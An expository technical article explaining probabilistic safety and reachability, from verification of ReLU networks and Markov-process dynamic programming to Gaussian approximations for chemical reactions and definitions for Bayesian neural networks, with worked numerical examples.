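# Probabilistic reachability and probabilistic safety as specifications for stochastic neural networks

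## Networks with random weights, and what is verified of a fixed network

A stochastic neural network gives random outputs for a given input, because its weights are random or because noise enters the computation. A common kind is the Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a mathematically stated requirement, called its specification. An ordinary network either meets a specification or fails it, but a stochastic network may meet it for some draws of its weights and fail it for others, so it makes sense to ask how likely it is to meet the specification. Two such probabilities come from the older analysis of stochastic processes. Probabilistic safety is the probability that a randomly drawn network maps every input in a chosen region into a set of allowed outputs.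 Probabilistic reachability is the probability that it maps at least one input in the region into a given set. Each is the probability of a condition that a network with fixed weights either meets or fails.

### A network as a function, fixed or random

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function g. The layer maps an input vector x to g(Ax + b), so the network computes a function from input vectors to output vectors. The activation function that matters most for verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer often applies softmax, which turns a vector of scores z into the positive numbers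 e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). These sum to one and serve as the network's confidence in each class, and the class with the highest confidence is the answer.

Two small networks in Bollig's notes show why a proof about such a function is useful. The first has two inputs and three ReLU units and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which one can check by hand is the larger of x₁ and x₂. The second has the same shape but less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum, but three results are weak evidence about other inputs, and nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether the pattern holds for them.

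Now collect all weights and biases in one vector w, and write f^w for the function that the network computes with those weights. To make a network Bayesian, one first chooses a prior, a distribution p(w) over weight vectors that does not depend on the data. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D into the posterior,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w),

which favours weight vectors under which the training labels are likely. Drawing one vector w from the posterior gives f^w, an ordinary deterministic network. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, build their whole method on this observation, since any tool that can analyse an ordinary network can analyse such a sampled network too.

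A network can also be random without being Bayesian. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but if they leave it on, each prediction comes from a different random part of the network. A designer can also inject noise, for example by adding a Gaussian random number to each unit of some layer on each run. Once the noise is drawn, the network is an ordinary function. A statement about all inputs in a region at once assumes that they share the same draw. Random weights satisfy this assumption automatically, because a single w defines the output for every input.

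The posterior over a neural network's weights has no closed form, because the network is not linear in its weights. Three approximations recur in the verification literature, and Cardelli and colleagues compare them.

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position, through the space of weight vectors. It borrows the equations of motion of a physical particle to move through that space faster. The chain's long-run distribution is the posterior, whatever shape the posterior has, and the result is a finite list of weight vectors.
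- Variational inference picks a simpler family of distributions q(w), for example an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its parameters until q is as close to the posterior as the family permits. Sampling from q is then cheap. The price is whatever the family cannot express.
- Monte Carlo dropout is a form of variational inference in which q multiplies weights by random zeros and ones. Drawing a network takes a series of coin tosses, which gives dropout at prediction time a Bayesian reading.

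A probability computed with draws from q applies to q, and it applies to the posterior only to the extent that the two distributions agree.

### Adversarial examples, reachability and safety

For most tasks, nobody can write down what a correct network would do. If we could formally define which pixel arrays show a dog, we would not need a network to recognise dogs. Researchers therefore verify weaker properties that they can state, and the one with the longest history in this field is a response to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly, often invisibly, from one the network classifies correctly. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) shows photographs of cars that a highly trained classifier labels correctly, next to near-identical copies that it labels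 as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse. Resizing, cropping or a change of lighting can have the same effect, and networks with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial examples.

A low average error rate doesn't protect a network against adversarial examples. The average weights each input by how often it occurs, and adversarial examples, as Cardelli and colleagues point out, often fill only a negligible part of the input space. Huang and colleagues therefore define safety for a single decision. They take a region of images around an image x, all so similar that a human would give them the same label. The network is safe at x for that region if it gives every point in the region the same class it gives x.

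With an input region T, a set U of outputs of interest and a set S of allowed outputs, the two questions about a fixed network are:

- Reachability: ∃ x ∈ T such that f^w(x) ∈ U.
- Safety: ∀ x ∈ T, f^w(x) ∈ S.

For a classifier that assigns class j to the test point x*, S is the set of output vectors whose largest entry is the j-th, and safety means that the class stays the same throughout T. In a regression task, S might be an interval.

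The network is safe for S if and only if it cannot reach the complement of S, because "every output lies in S" is false exactly when some output lies outside S. An adversarial example is an input in T whose output lies outside S. A failed attack proves little about safety, because most attack algorithms follow gradients or other heuristics and can miss adversarial examples that exist.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, pose reachability as a question about numbers. They choose a function o of the outputs, such as the confidence in one class, and compute its smallest and largest value over T, up to an error tolerance ε. If T is a box, every value between the two extremes also occurs, because the function is continuous. Safety then takes a single maximisation. Write c_i(x) for the confidence in class i. Leaving ties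 aside, the network keeps class j throughout T exactly when

max over x ∈ T and i ≠ j of ( c_i(x) − c_j(x) ) ≤ 0.

Conversely, a tool that only answers safety queries can find the extremes by bisection. One checks whether the output stays below a threshold t everywhere in T, then raises or lowers t and checks again. In their comparison of running times, Ruan and colleagues list results obtained this way from Reluplex, a yes-or-no verifier for ReLU networks.

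The experiments used images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and let eight pixels take any value. For one image of a 0, which the network classified correctly with 99.95% confidence, the confidence in 0 ranged from 74.36% to 99.98%. That leaves at most 25.64% for the other nine classes combined, so no setting of those eight pixels changes the classification. For a second network, varying a different group of eight pixels in an image of a 9 gave confidences in 9 from 1.8% to 100%, and at the lowest confidence the network classified the image as an 8. All seven networks in the study had test accuracies between 95% and 99%, but none was safe on every image tested.

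The algorithm behind these ranges needs a Lipschitz constant K, a number such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. If the function has value v at one point, it is at least v − K·d at distance d. Each further evaluation tightens this lower bound on the minimum, and the smallest value seen so far is an upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds are within ε of each other. The guarantee holds only if K is large enough. A practical variant in the same paper estimates K from the slopes seen so far, but its convergence argument guarantees a large enough K only in the limit, so a search that stops early could use a K that is too small.

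### Bounding the outputs layer by layer

Interval bound propagation is a way to prove safety with less computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer from input to output. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight, and the upper bound does the reverse. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both bounds gives the bounds on its output.

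Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

Let the test point be x* = (2, 2), where y = 4, and let T contain all points with both coordinates between 1 and 3. Suppose the safe set is y ≥ 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [2, 6], so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2, 2], so h₂ lies in [0, 2]. The output therefore lies between 2 − 2 = 0 and 6 − 0 = 6. This bound is correct, but it does not settle whether y can fall below 1.

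The true range is [2, 6], since y equals x₂ plus the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The bound of 0 comes from combining h₁ = 2, which needs both inputs at 1, with h₂ = 2, which needs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. No single input does both. Cutting T into four smaller boxes removes much of this slack:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | [1, 3] | [2, 6] | [−2, 2] | [0, 6] |
| [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [2, 4] | [−1, 1] | [1, 4] |
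| [2, 3] | [1, 2] | [3, 5] | [0, 2] | [1, 5] |
| [1, 2] | [2, 3] | [3, 5] | [−2, 0] | [3, 5] |
| [2, 3] | [2, 3] | [4, 6] | [−1, 1] | [3, 6] |

y is at least 1 in all four quarters, which together cover T, so the network is safe. Sixteen boxes would raise the lower bound to 1.5. This takes little computation with two inputs, but halving every side of a box in d dimensions produces 2^d boxes, and an image has thousands of inputs.

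Better bounds reduce the need for cutting. On [−2, 2], ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Substituting this upper bound for h₂ gives y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1, which is at least 1 on all of T. One pass over the whole box now proves safety, because the bound accounts for the inputs that the two hidden units share. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, propagates linear bounds of this general kind and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into cases, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

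### The cost of an exact answer

We can also find the exact minimum in the example by splitting it into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is active and y = 2x₂; otherwise it is inactive and y = x₁ + x₂. Minimizing y in each case is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, and the minimum is 2 in both. A network with n units that could be either active or inactive may have 2^n such cases, and there are strong reasons to think that no algorithm avoids this growth in general.

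In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues claimed that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for the problem would yield fast methods for thousands of others for which no fast method is known. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) accept the claim but find gaps in both halves of the proof. To establish the certificate, the original proof guesses an input and runs the network on it, but doesn't show that the input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active, which reduces the problem to a linear program, and any linear program that has a solution has a short one.

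The other half encodes a logical formula as a network whose inputs stand for true and false, which requires a small component that accepts only inputs near 0 or 1. The component of Katz and colleagues also accepted other values. The repaired one computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The result holds with this repair. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

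Safety is the negation of reachability, so it belongs to the complementary complexity class, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the "for every input" question is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but a safe network may have no short proof of its safety.

Later results show that the problem stays hard when it is restricted or approximated. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves coNP-hardness for one hidden layer, one output and any threshold, over any input set T that contains an open region, whatever its shape. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that even approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard. They also show that having few inputs does not make the problem easy,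 because under standard assumptions the running time cannot be polynomial in the size of the network with an exponent that stays the same as inputs are added. The problem is still decidable, because Bollig translates any ReLU network into linear real arithmetic, and an algorithm can decide every sentence of that logic, including those with many alternating quantifiers.

Uncertain weights make verification harder. For networks without activation functions, safety can be checked with a linear program when the weights are fixed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that if the parameters may vary within tiny boxes, verifying the same networks becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

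Verifiers do better in practice than the worst case suggests, though their results are uneven. Teams have competed on shared benchmarks every year since 2020, and α,β-CROWN came first in both 2025 and 2026. The benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, range from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 2025 and 2026 competition reports both still describe neural network verification as an open problem. On six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14.33% of those on the hardest classifier. Verifying a stochastic network can take many times more computation, because a method that works by sampling has to settle a query of this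 kind for every weight vector it draws.

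## Reachability and safety probabilities for processes that evolve in time

Probabilistic reachability and probabilistic safety come from control engineering, where they describe systems whose state changes over time, partly at random, such as an aircraft in wind or a building with unreliable heating. The safety probability of such a system is the chance that it stays within acceptable conditions throughout some period. For a Bayesian neural network, the inputs in a region take the place of moments in time.

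### Staying safe at every step

Let s_k be the state of a system at step k, such as the temperature of a room. In a discrete-time Markov process, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. The transition kernel T gives this distribution. For any set C of states, T(C | s) is the probability that the next state lies in C when the current state is s. If there are finitely many states, T is a table of probabilities in which each row sums to one. If the state is a temperature, T(· | s) might be a normal distribution whose mean depends on s.

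Now choose a safe set A, write Ā for all other states, and fix a horizon N, the number of steps of interest. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, define two probabilities for a process that starts in s_0:

- Safety: p_stay(A) = P( s_k ∈ A for all k from 0 to N ).
- Reachability: p_enter(Ā) = P( s_k ∈ Ā for some k from 0 to N ).

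Every path either stays in A for the whole period or enters Ā at some step, so the two probabilities sum to one. The definitions go back to a conference paper by largely the same group, Amin, Abate and colleagues (2006), *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, which starts from the probability of entering an unsafe set. The 2006 paper uses A for that unsafe set, not for the safe set as in the 2008 paper.

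A chain with three states is enough to see how the probabilities behave. States 1 and 2 are safe and state 3 is unsafe.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Starting in state 2, the process can stay safe for two steps along four paths: 2→1→1 with probability 0.45, 2→1→2 with 0.05, 2→2→1 with 0.15 and 2→2→2 with 0.09. The safety probability is the sum of these probabilities, 0.74.

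The table has no row for state 3 because a path that enters state 3 has failed, whatever it does next. The row would matter if we only wanted to know where the process is at a given moment. Suppose that state 3 always leads back to state 1. Starting from state 2, the process is then in a safe state with probability 0.8 after one step and 0.94 after two, but the probability that it is safe at both steps is only 0.74. The probabilities of being safe at each single step are therefore not enough to find the safety probability, which also depends on whether the failures at different steps happen on the same paths.

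### Working backwards from the last step

Adding up the probabilities of safe paths one by one soon becomes impossible, because even with two safe states the number of safe paths doubles at every step and exceeds 10^18 after 60 steps. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving the problem for the last step first and then moving back one step at a time.

Let V_k(s) be the probability that the process stays in A from step k up to step N, given that it is in state s at step k. Write 1_A(s) for the indicator of A, which is 1 if s lies in A and 0 otherwise. At the last step only the current state counts, so V_N(s) = 1_A(s). At an earlier step, the process has failed if s is unsafe. If s is safe, it moves to a random next state s′ and must stay safe from there on, which happens with probability V_{k+1}(s′). The Markov property matters here, because the chance of staying safe from s′ onwards does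 not depend on how the process came to s′. Averaging over s′ gives the backward recursion

V_k(s) = 1_A(s) · E[ V_{k+1}(s_{k+1}) | s_k = s ],

and V_0(s_0) is the safety probability. For the example with N = 2:

| State | V_2 | V_1 | V_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.74 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One pass gives the safety probability for every starting state, and extending the horizon by one step adds only one column. With three steps the probabilities fall to 0.956 and 0.712. A process that starts in state 1 has a probability below 8% of staying safe for 100 steps, and this probability goes to zero as the horizon grows, so a safety probability for such a process means little unless the horizon is stated.

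Abate and colleagues derive the recursion from a formula for a single path. The product 1_A(s_0) · 1_A(s_1) · … · 1_A(s_N) equals 1 if every state on the path is safe and 0 if any is not, so its expected value is the safety probability. One can equally well look for failures. The maximum of 1_Ā(s_0), …, 1_Ā(s_N) equals 1 if at least one state is unsafe, and its expected value is the reachability probability. This second formula leads to a recursion of its own, which starts from W_N(s) = 1_Ā(s) and continues with

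W_k(s) = 1_Ā(s) + 1_A(s) · E[ W_{k+1}(s_{k+1}) | s_k = s ].

In the example, W_0 is 0.02 for state 1 and 0.26 for state 2. On every path the product equals one minus the maximum, so W_k = 1 − V_k at every step, and one can run whichever recursion is more convenient.

For continuous states, the expected value is an integral that rarely has a closed form. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, show that two seemingly different families of methods both approximate this recursion. Finite abstractions divide the state space into cells and replace the process with one that has finitely many states. The other family needs no cells and uses a stochastic barrier function B, which is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and rises on average by no more than some constant c in a step from any safe state. Working backwards as before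 gives W_0(s_0) ≤ B(s_0) + cN. In the three-state chain, B = (0, 0.25, 1) meets these conditions with c = 0.025. Over two steps, this bounds the probability of failure by 0.05 from state 1 and 0.30 from state 2, where the true values are 0.02 and 0.26. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, abstractions can come arbitrarily close to the best possible bound with enough computation, but methods based on barrier functions have no such guarantee.

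### Hybrid systems and controllers

The systems in the 2006 and 2008 papers are hybrid, meaning that their state has a discrete part, called the mode, and a continuous part. For a heated room, the mode is whether the heater is on or off, and the continuous part is the temperature. At each step the system draws its next mode from one distribution and then its next continuous state from another, which may depend on whether the mode has just changed. Mode changes can be optional or forced. The designer can force one when the temperature leaves some range by setting the probability of staying in the current mode to zero outside that range. These distributions combine into a single transition kernel for the pair of mode and continuous state, so the recursion applies without changes.

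The systems are also controlled, so the kernel depends on an input u that someone chooses at every step. A Markov policy is a rule that picks this input from the current state, and it may use a different rule at each step. Once the policy is fixed, the result is again a Markov process with a safety probability. A policy is maximally safe if it gives the highest possible safety probability from every starting state in A. To find one, we choose the best input at each stage of the recursion:

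V*_k(s) = 1_A(s) · sup over u of E[ V*_{k+1}(s_{k+1}) | s_k = s, u ].

Suppose that in state 2 of the example the controller can also "wait", which keeps the process in state 2 with probability 0.85 and sends it to state 3 with probability 0.15. With one step left, waiting is better because it succeeds with probability 0.85, compared with 0.8 for the original option. With two steps left, the original option is better because choosing it first gives a success probability of 0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.85 = 0.755, while waiting first gives 0.85 · 0.85 = 0.7225. So the controller should first try to return to state 1 and should wait only at the last step, when it no longer has time to benefit from reaching state 1. Using the same option at both steps gives a lower probability of success than this strategy.

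A maximally safe policy may not exist, because with a continuous range of inputs, policies may bring the safety probability arbitrarily close to its upper limit without any policy reaching it. Abate and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a maximally safe policy to exist, which always holds if the number of possible inputs is finite.

One can also fix the required probability in advance and find the starting states that meet it. The probabilistic safe set of a policy is the set of starting states from which the process stays safe under that policy with probability at least 1 − ε. The maximal probabilistic safe set is the set of starting states from which the highest achievable probability of staying safe is at least 1 − ε. In the original chain without the waiting option, the safe set over two steps contains only state 1 if the required probability is 0.9, and both safe states if it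 is 0.7.

The case study in the 2008 paper has two rooms that should stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours (60 ten-minute steps), with an outside temperature of 6 °C. Only one room can be heated at a time. A command to change the mode works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and puts the system in the wrong mode with probability 0.1. From some starting temperatures, the maximally safe policy keeps both rooms in this range with probability at least 0.97. The maximal safe set shrinks as the required probability rises, and the simulated paths that left the permitted range had started close to its edge. The best policy hardly changes until the last few steps, so a controller that applied the first step's rule at every step would be nearly as safe.

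Amin and colleagues had found the same pattern for a single room with a thermostat. One minute before the end of a ten-hour period, a heater that is off should stay off unless the temperature is close to the lower limit. Earlier in the period, the best policy switches it on well before the temperature falls that low. They report maximal safety probabilities of 0.991 for the interval from 70 to 80 °F, 0.978 for 72 to 78 °F and 0.802 for 74 to 76 °F. It is plausible that the probability falls as the interval narrows, but the last value cannot follow from the parameters printed in the paper. The random noise has a standard deviation of 1 °F per minute, and a normal variable with that spread falls in a two-degree interval with probability at most 0.68, so no policy could reach 0.802 over even a single minute. The example illustrates the method, but its numbers are not reliable as a benchmark.

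Small changes to the recursion cover further requirements. If the safe set changes over time, each step uses the indicator of its own set. A designer can then require a temperature to approach a set point by narrowing the permitted range at each step. To limit how often the heater switches, the designer can add a switch counter to the state and treat states with too high a count as unsafe. Each added variable enlarges the state space, and this growth is the main weakness of the method. Amin and colleagues divided one temperature into 100 values. The same resolution for five rooms would require 100^5, or ten billion, temperature combinations for each mode.

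A policy of this kind also assumes that the controller has access to the exact state. In *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lesser and Oishi (2014) study controllers that receive only noisy or incomplete measurements. They warn that a calculation that ignores these measurement limits may overestimate the probability of staying safe.

### Reaching a target without entering danger

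In a reach-avoid problem, the process must enter a target set K within N steps and stay in the safe set A until then. For example, an aircraft should reach its destination without coming too close to another aircraft on the way. Lesser and Oishi credit Summers and Lygeros with extending the 2008 framework to this problem in 2010. The recursion starts from R_N(s) = 1_K(s). At earlier steps, R_k(s) is 1 if s is in K, 0 if s is outside both K and A, and the expected value of R_{k+1} at the next state otherwise.

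If the process starts in state 2 and the target is state 1, it reaches state 1 before state 3 within two steps with probability 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.65. It enters state 3 first with probability 0.26, and it is still in state 2 with probability 0.09. A process can thus fail a reach-avoid requirement without entering an unsafe state. If A contains all states, there is nothing to avoid, and the reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching K.

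In one variant, the process must be in the target at the final time, so an earlier visit does not count. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) treats both versions for diffusions, which are processes that move continuously and randomly in continuous time. Barrier functions also work here, and *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) derives them for safety and reach-avoid requirements from one dynamic programming framework.

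These questions are older than the papers on hybrid systems. A gambler who wants to win a certain sum before going broke faces a reach-avoid problem, and *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) cites the classic book *How to Gamble if You Must*. The hitting time of a set is the first step at which the process enters it, and the reachability probability is the probability that the hitting time is at most N. Much of the earlier work on stochastic hybrid systems used continuous time, often to predict conflicts between aircraft. In continuous time, even proving that the event "the process enters the set at some moment" has a well-defined probability takes considerable mathematics. Abate and colleagues chose discrete time partly to avoid this difficulty.

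The terminology is not fully settled. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) defines a probabilistic reachable set as a set that contains the state at a given time with probability at least 1 − δ. In this definition, the probability is given and the set must be found, and the guarantee covers a single time instead of a whole period. Such sets are useful when noise is unbounded. For example, a process that adds a normally distributed random number to its state at each step could in principle end up anywhere, so an engineer learns nothing from the set of all possible states.

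### Chemical reactions and a Gaussian approximation

Chemical reactions in cells are a different kind of random process. A chemical reaction network is a list of substances, called species, and the reactions between them, each with a rate. The state is the number of molecules of each species. Reactions happen at random times, and this randomness matters when there are few molecules, so one may want to know the probability that a protein ever exceeds some level. Calculating this probability exactly requires one differential equation for each reachable state, and the number of these states grows exponentially with the number of species and can be infinite.

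Bortolussi, Cardelli and colleagues (2016), in *Approximation of Probabilistic Reachability for Chemical Reaction Networks*, replace the exact process with a Gaussian process, a random function of time whose values at any finite set of times have a joint normal distribution. If M is the size of the system (in essence its volume), the vector of molecule counts X(t) is approximately

M · Φ(t) + √M · G(t).

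Here Φ(t) is the path the concentrations would follow without randomness, and G(t) is a normally distributed fluctuation with mean zero. This is the linear noise approximation. The number of differential equations it requires grows with the square of the number of species and does not depend on the number of molecules.

The target must be a condition on a weighted sum of the molecule counts, for instance that the count of one species, or the difference between two, lies in one or more given intervals. The method computes the probability that the sum meets this condition at some moment between t₁ and t₂. A target can also combine several such conditions, which makes it a polytope (a region with flat sides), but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of different sums. The method restricts targets in this way because a weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself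 normal, so the algorithm only has to track a single number Z(t) instead of a state with one dimension per species.

It does so in discrete steps of length h. For a normal distribution, the value at one time determines the distribution at the next by a standard formula. Write m(t) for the mean of Z(t), v(t) for its variance and c for the covariance between Z(t) and Z(t + h). Given Z(t) = z, the next value is normal with

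mean m(t + h) + (c / v(t)) · (z − m(t)) and variance v(t + h) − c² / v(t).

This is the transition kernel. The algorithm divides the possible values of Z into small cells and integrates the normal density over each cell, which gives a Markov chain with a manageable number of states. It then makes the target absorbing, so a path that enters it stays there, and moves the probabilities forward in time. The reachability probability is the total probability in the target at t₂.

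For the three-state chain, this agrees with the backward recursion. If state 3 is absorbing and the chain starts in state 2, the probabilities of the three states are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one step, and 0.60, 0.14 and 0.26 after two. The 0.26 is the reachability probability W_0 found earlier. Calculating forwards gives the result for only one starting state, which is enough when the initial molecule counts are known.

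Bortolussi and colleagues treat Z as a Markov process, but a weighted sum of the components of a Markov process need not be one. Two states may contain equally many molecules of a protein but different amounts of the substance from which it forms, and then the protein count alone does not determine what is likely to happen next. In such cases the chain is a further approximation. The paper includes a theorem that the error vanishes as the cells and time steps shrink and the system grows, but its proof relies on Z being Markov. Even where the theorem holds, it gives no bound on the error for a system of a given size, as Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge. The main evidence for the result's accuracy is comparison with simulations, because the result is neither a certified bound nor a statistical estimate with a stated confidence.

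The larger of the two experiments concerns a phosphorelay, a network of seven species in which three layers of proteins pass on a chemical signal. Bortolussi and colleagues compute the probability that the activated form of the third protein exceeds a threshold within a time limit, for limits between 0 and 10 seconds. They compare the results with estimates from 30,000 simulations for each limit.

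| Molecules per layer | Threshold | Step h | Average error | Largest error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.0088 | 0.11 | 97 s |
| 200 | 180 | 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.0217 | 130 s |
| 100 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.0381 | 0.24 | 28 s |
| 200 | 180 | 0.5 | 0.0289 | 0.14 | 39 s |

These are absolute differences between probabilities, so a largest error of 0.24 is serious, and even 0.11 would be too much for most safety claims. Smaller time steps clearly reduce the errors. The errors are also smaller for the larger system, as the theory predicts, but its threshold is a larger fraction of the molecules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The simulations have a confidence interval of 0.01, which makes the smallest average errors hard to interpret. The method is much faster than simulation, which took several hours per property according to the extended version,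 *Central Limit Model Checking* by Bortolussi, Cardelli and colleagues (2018). That version reprints the error figures but labels them as relative errors.

The same network, with 50 molecules per layer, is another example of the difference between being in a set and reaching it. The probability that the activated protein rises above 40 at some point in the first ten seconds exceeds 0.3, but the probability that it is above 40, averaged over those ten seconds, is at most 0.3.

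In the other experiment, a gene produces messenger RNA, the molecule that carries its instructions, at a rate of 0.5 per second, and each molecule decays at a rate of 0.0029 per second. The average count therefore levels off at 0.5 / 0.0029, or about 172. Bortolussi and colleagues estimate the probability that the count reaches about 175 within 1,000 seconds. Earlier approximations gave a probability of zero because they were based on when the average enters the target, which it never does. Random fluctuations do carry the count that far, and the Gaussian process accounts for them. Its largest error was 0.022 with steps of 1.85 seconds and 0.13 with steps of 5 seconds.

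## The definitions for Bayesian neural networks

A stochastic process is a collection of random variables, one for each value of an index. For the heated rooms, the index is time and the variables are the temperatures. A Bayesian neural network also has a random output at each input, so it is a stochastic process whose index is the input. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a BNN in these terms. The safety probability then carries over by exchanging one index for the other:

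| Process in time | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|
| time step k | input x |
| steps 0 to N | input region T |
| state s_k | output f^w(x) |
| path of the process | sampled network f^w |
| safe set A | safe set S |
| P( s_k ∈ A for all k from 0 to N ) | P( f^w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T ) |

A sampled network has an output at every input, just as a path has a state at every step. In both cases, a single unsafe value makes the whole sample unsafe.

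A network with two random weights is small enough to work out by hand:

f(x) = w₁ · max(x, 0) + w₂ · max(−x, 0).

The network's graph is a V with its tip at zero, where w₁ sets the slope of the right arm and w₂ that of the left. Let w₁ and w₂ be independent normal variables with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, let T be the interval [−1, 1], and let S contain all outputs up to 1.5. The output lies between 0 and w₁ on the right half of T, and between 0 and w₂ on the left half, so a sampled network is safe exactly when neither weight exceeds 1.5. This limit is one standard deviation above the mean, so each weight is at most 1.5 with probability 0.841, and the safety probability is 0.841² ≈ 0.708. The probability of reaching the unsafe set is 1 − 0.708 = 0.292, of which 0.267 comes from draws where exactly one weight exceeds 1.5 and 0.025 from draws where both do.

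### Why the backward recursion does not carry over

The backward recursion needs a last step and a next state, but there is no such order among images or among the points in a box of inputs.

The values of a single input variable can be ordered from left to right, but the Markov property usually still fails. Take f(x) = a + b·x with random a and b. Knowing only f(0) leaves f(1) uncertain, but also knowing f(−1) determines it, since f(1) = 2f(0) − f(−1). The past adds information beyond the present value because one draw of the weights determines the whole function, whereas a Markov process in time can receive new randomness at every step. The V-shaped network is an exception. Its arms have independent weights and meet at an output that is always zero, so the left arm doesn't help predict the right one. Adding a random bias would make the Markov property fail here too.

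Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, do obtain a backward recursion for Bayesian networks, by letting the layers take the place of time. The state is the vector of values that leave a layer. If the weights of different layers are independent, the next layer's values depend on the past only through the current ones. Let V_k(z) be the expected final output when hidden layer k has the values z. One first computes V for the last hidden layer and then works back with

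V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k(z′) ],

where z′ is the random vector that layer k produces from z. At the input layer, V_0(x) is the network's expected output at x. This recursion follows one input, but the safety probability depends on what the same weights do at every input in T. To compute it this way, the state would have to contain each layer's values for all inputs in T simultaneously, which are usually infinitely many.

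### Safety and invariance for Gaussian processes

The first definitions of this kind from the group that later studied Bayesian networks concern Gaussian processes, here with an input as the index instead of time. The posterior of a Gaussian process has a closed form, and very wide neural networks with random weights behave approximately like Gaussian processes. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, take a test point x* in T and ask how the random output z(x) changes when x moves away from x*. With D for the training data and z_i for the i-th component of the output, they define two probabilities:

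- Probabilistic safety: φ₁ = P( ∃ x ∈ T such that z_i(x*) − z_i(x) > δ | D ). Component i is safe with probability 1 − ε if φ₁ ≤ ε.
- Probabilistic invariance: φ₂ = P( ∃ x ∈ T such that ‖z(x) − z(x*)‖ > δ | D ). The process is δ-invariant with probability 1 − ε if φ₂ ≤ ε.

Both are probabilities of failure. The first covers a single output component and counts only decreases below its value at x*, which suits cases where the danger is a drop in the correct class's score. The second measures the distance between whole output vectors, so it also counts increases.

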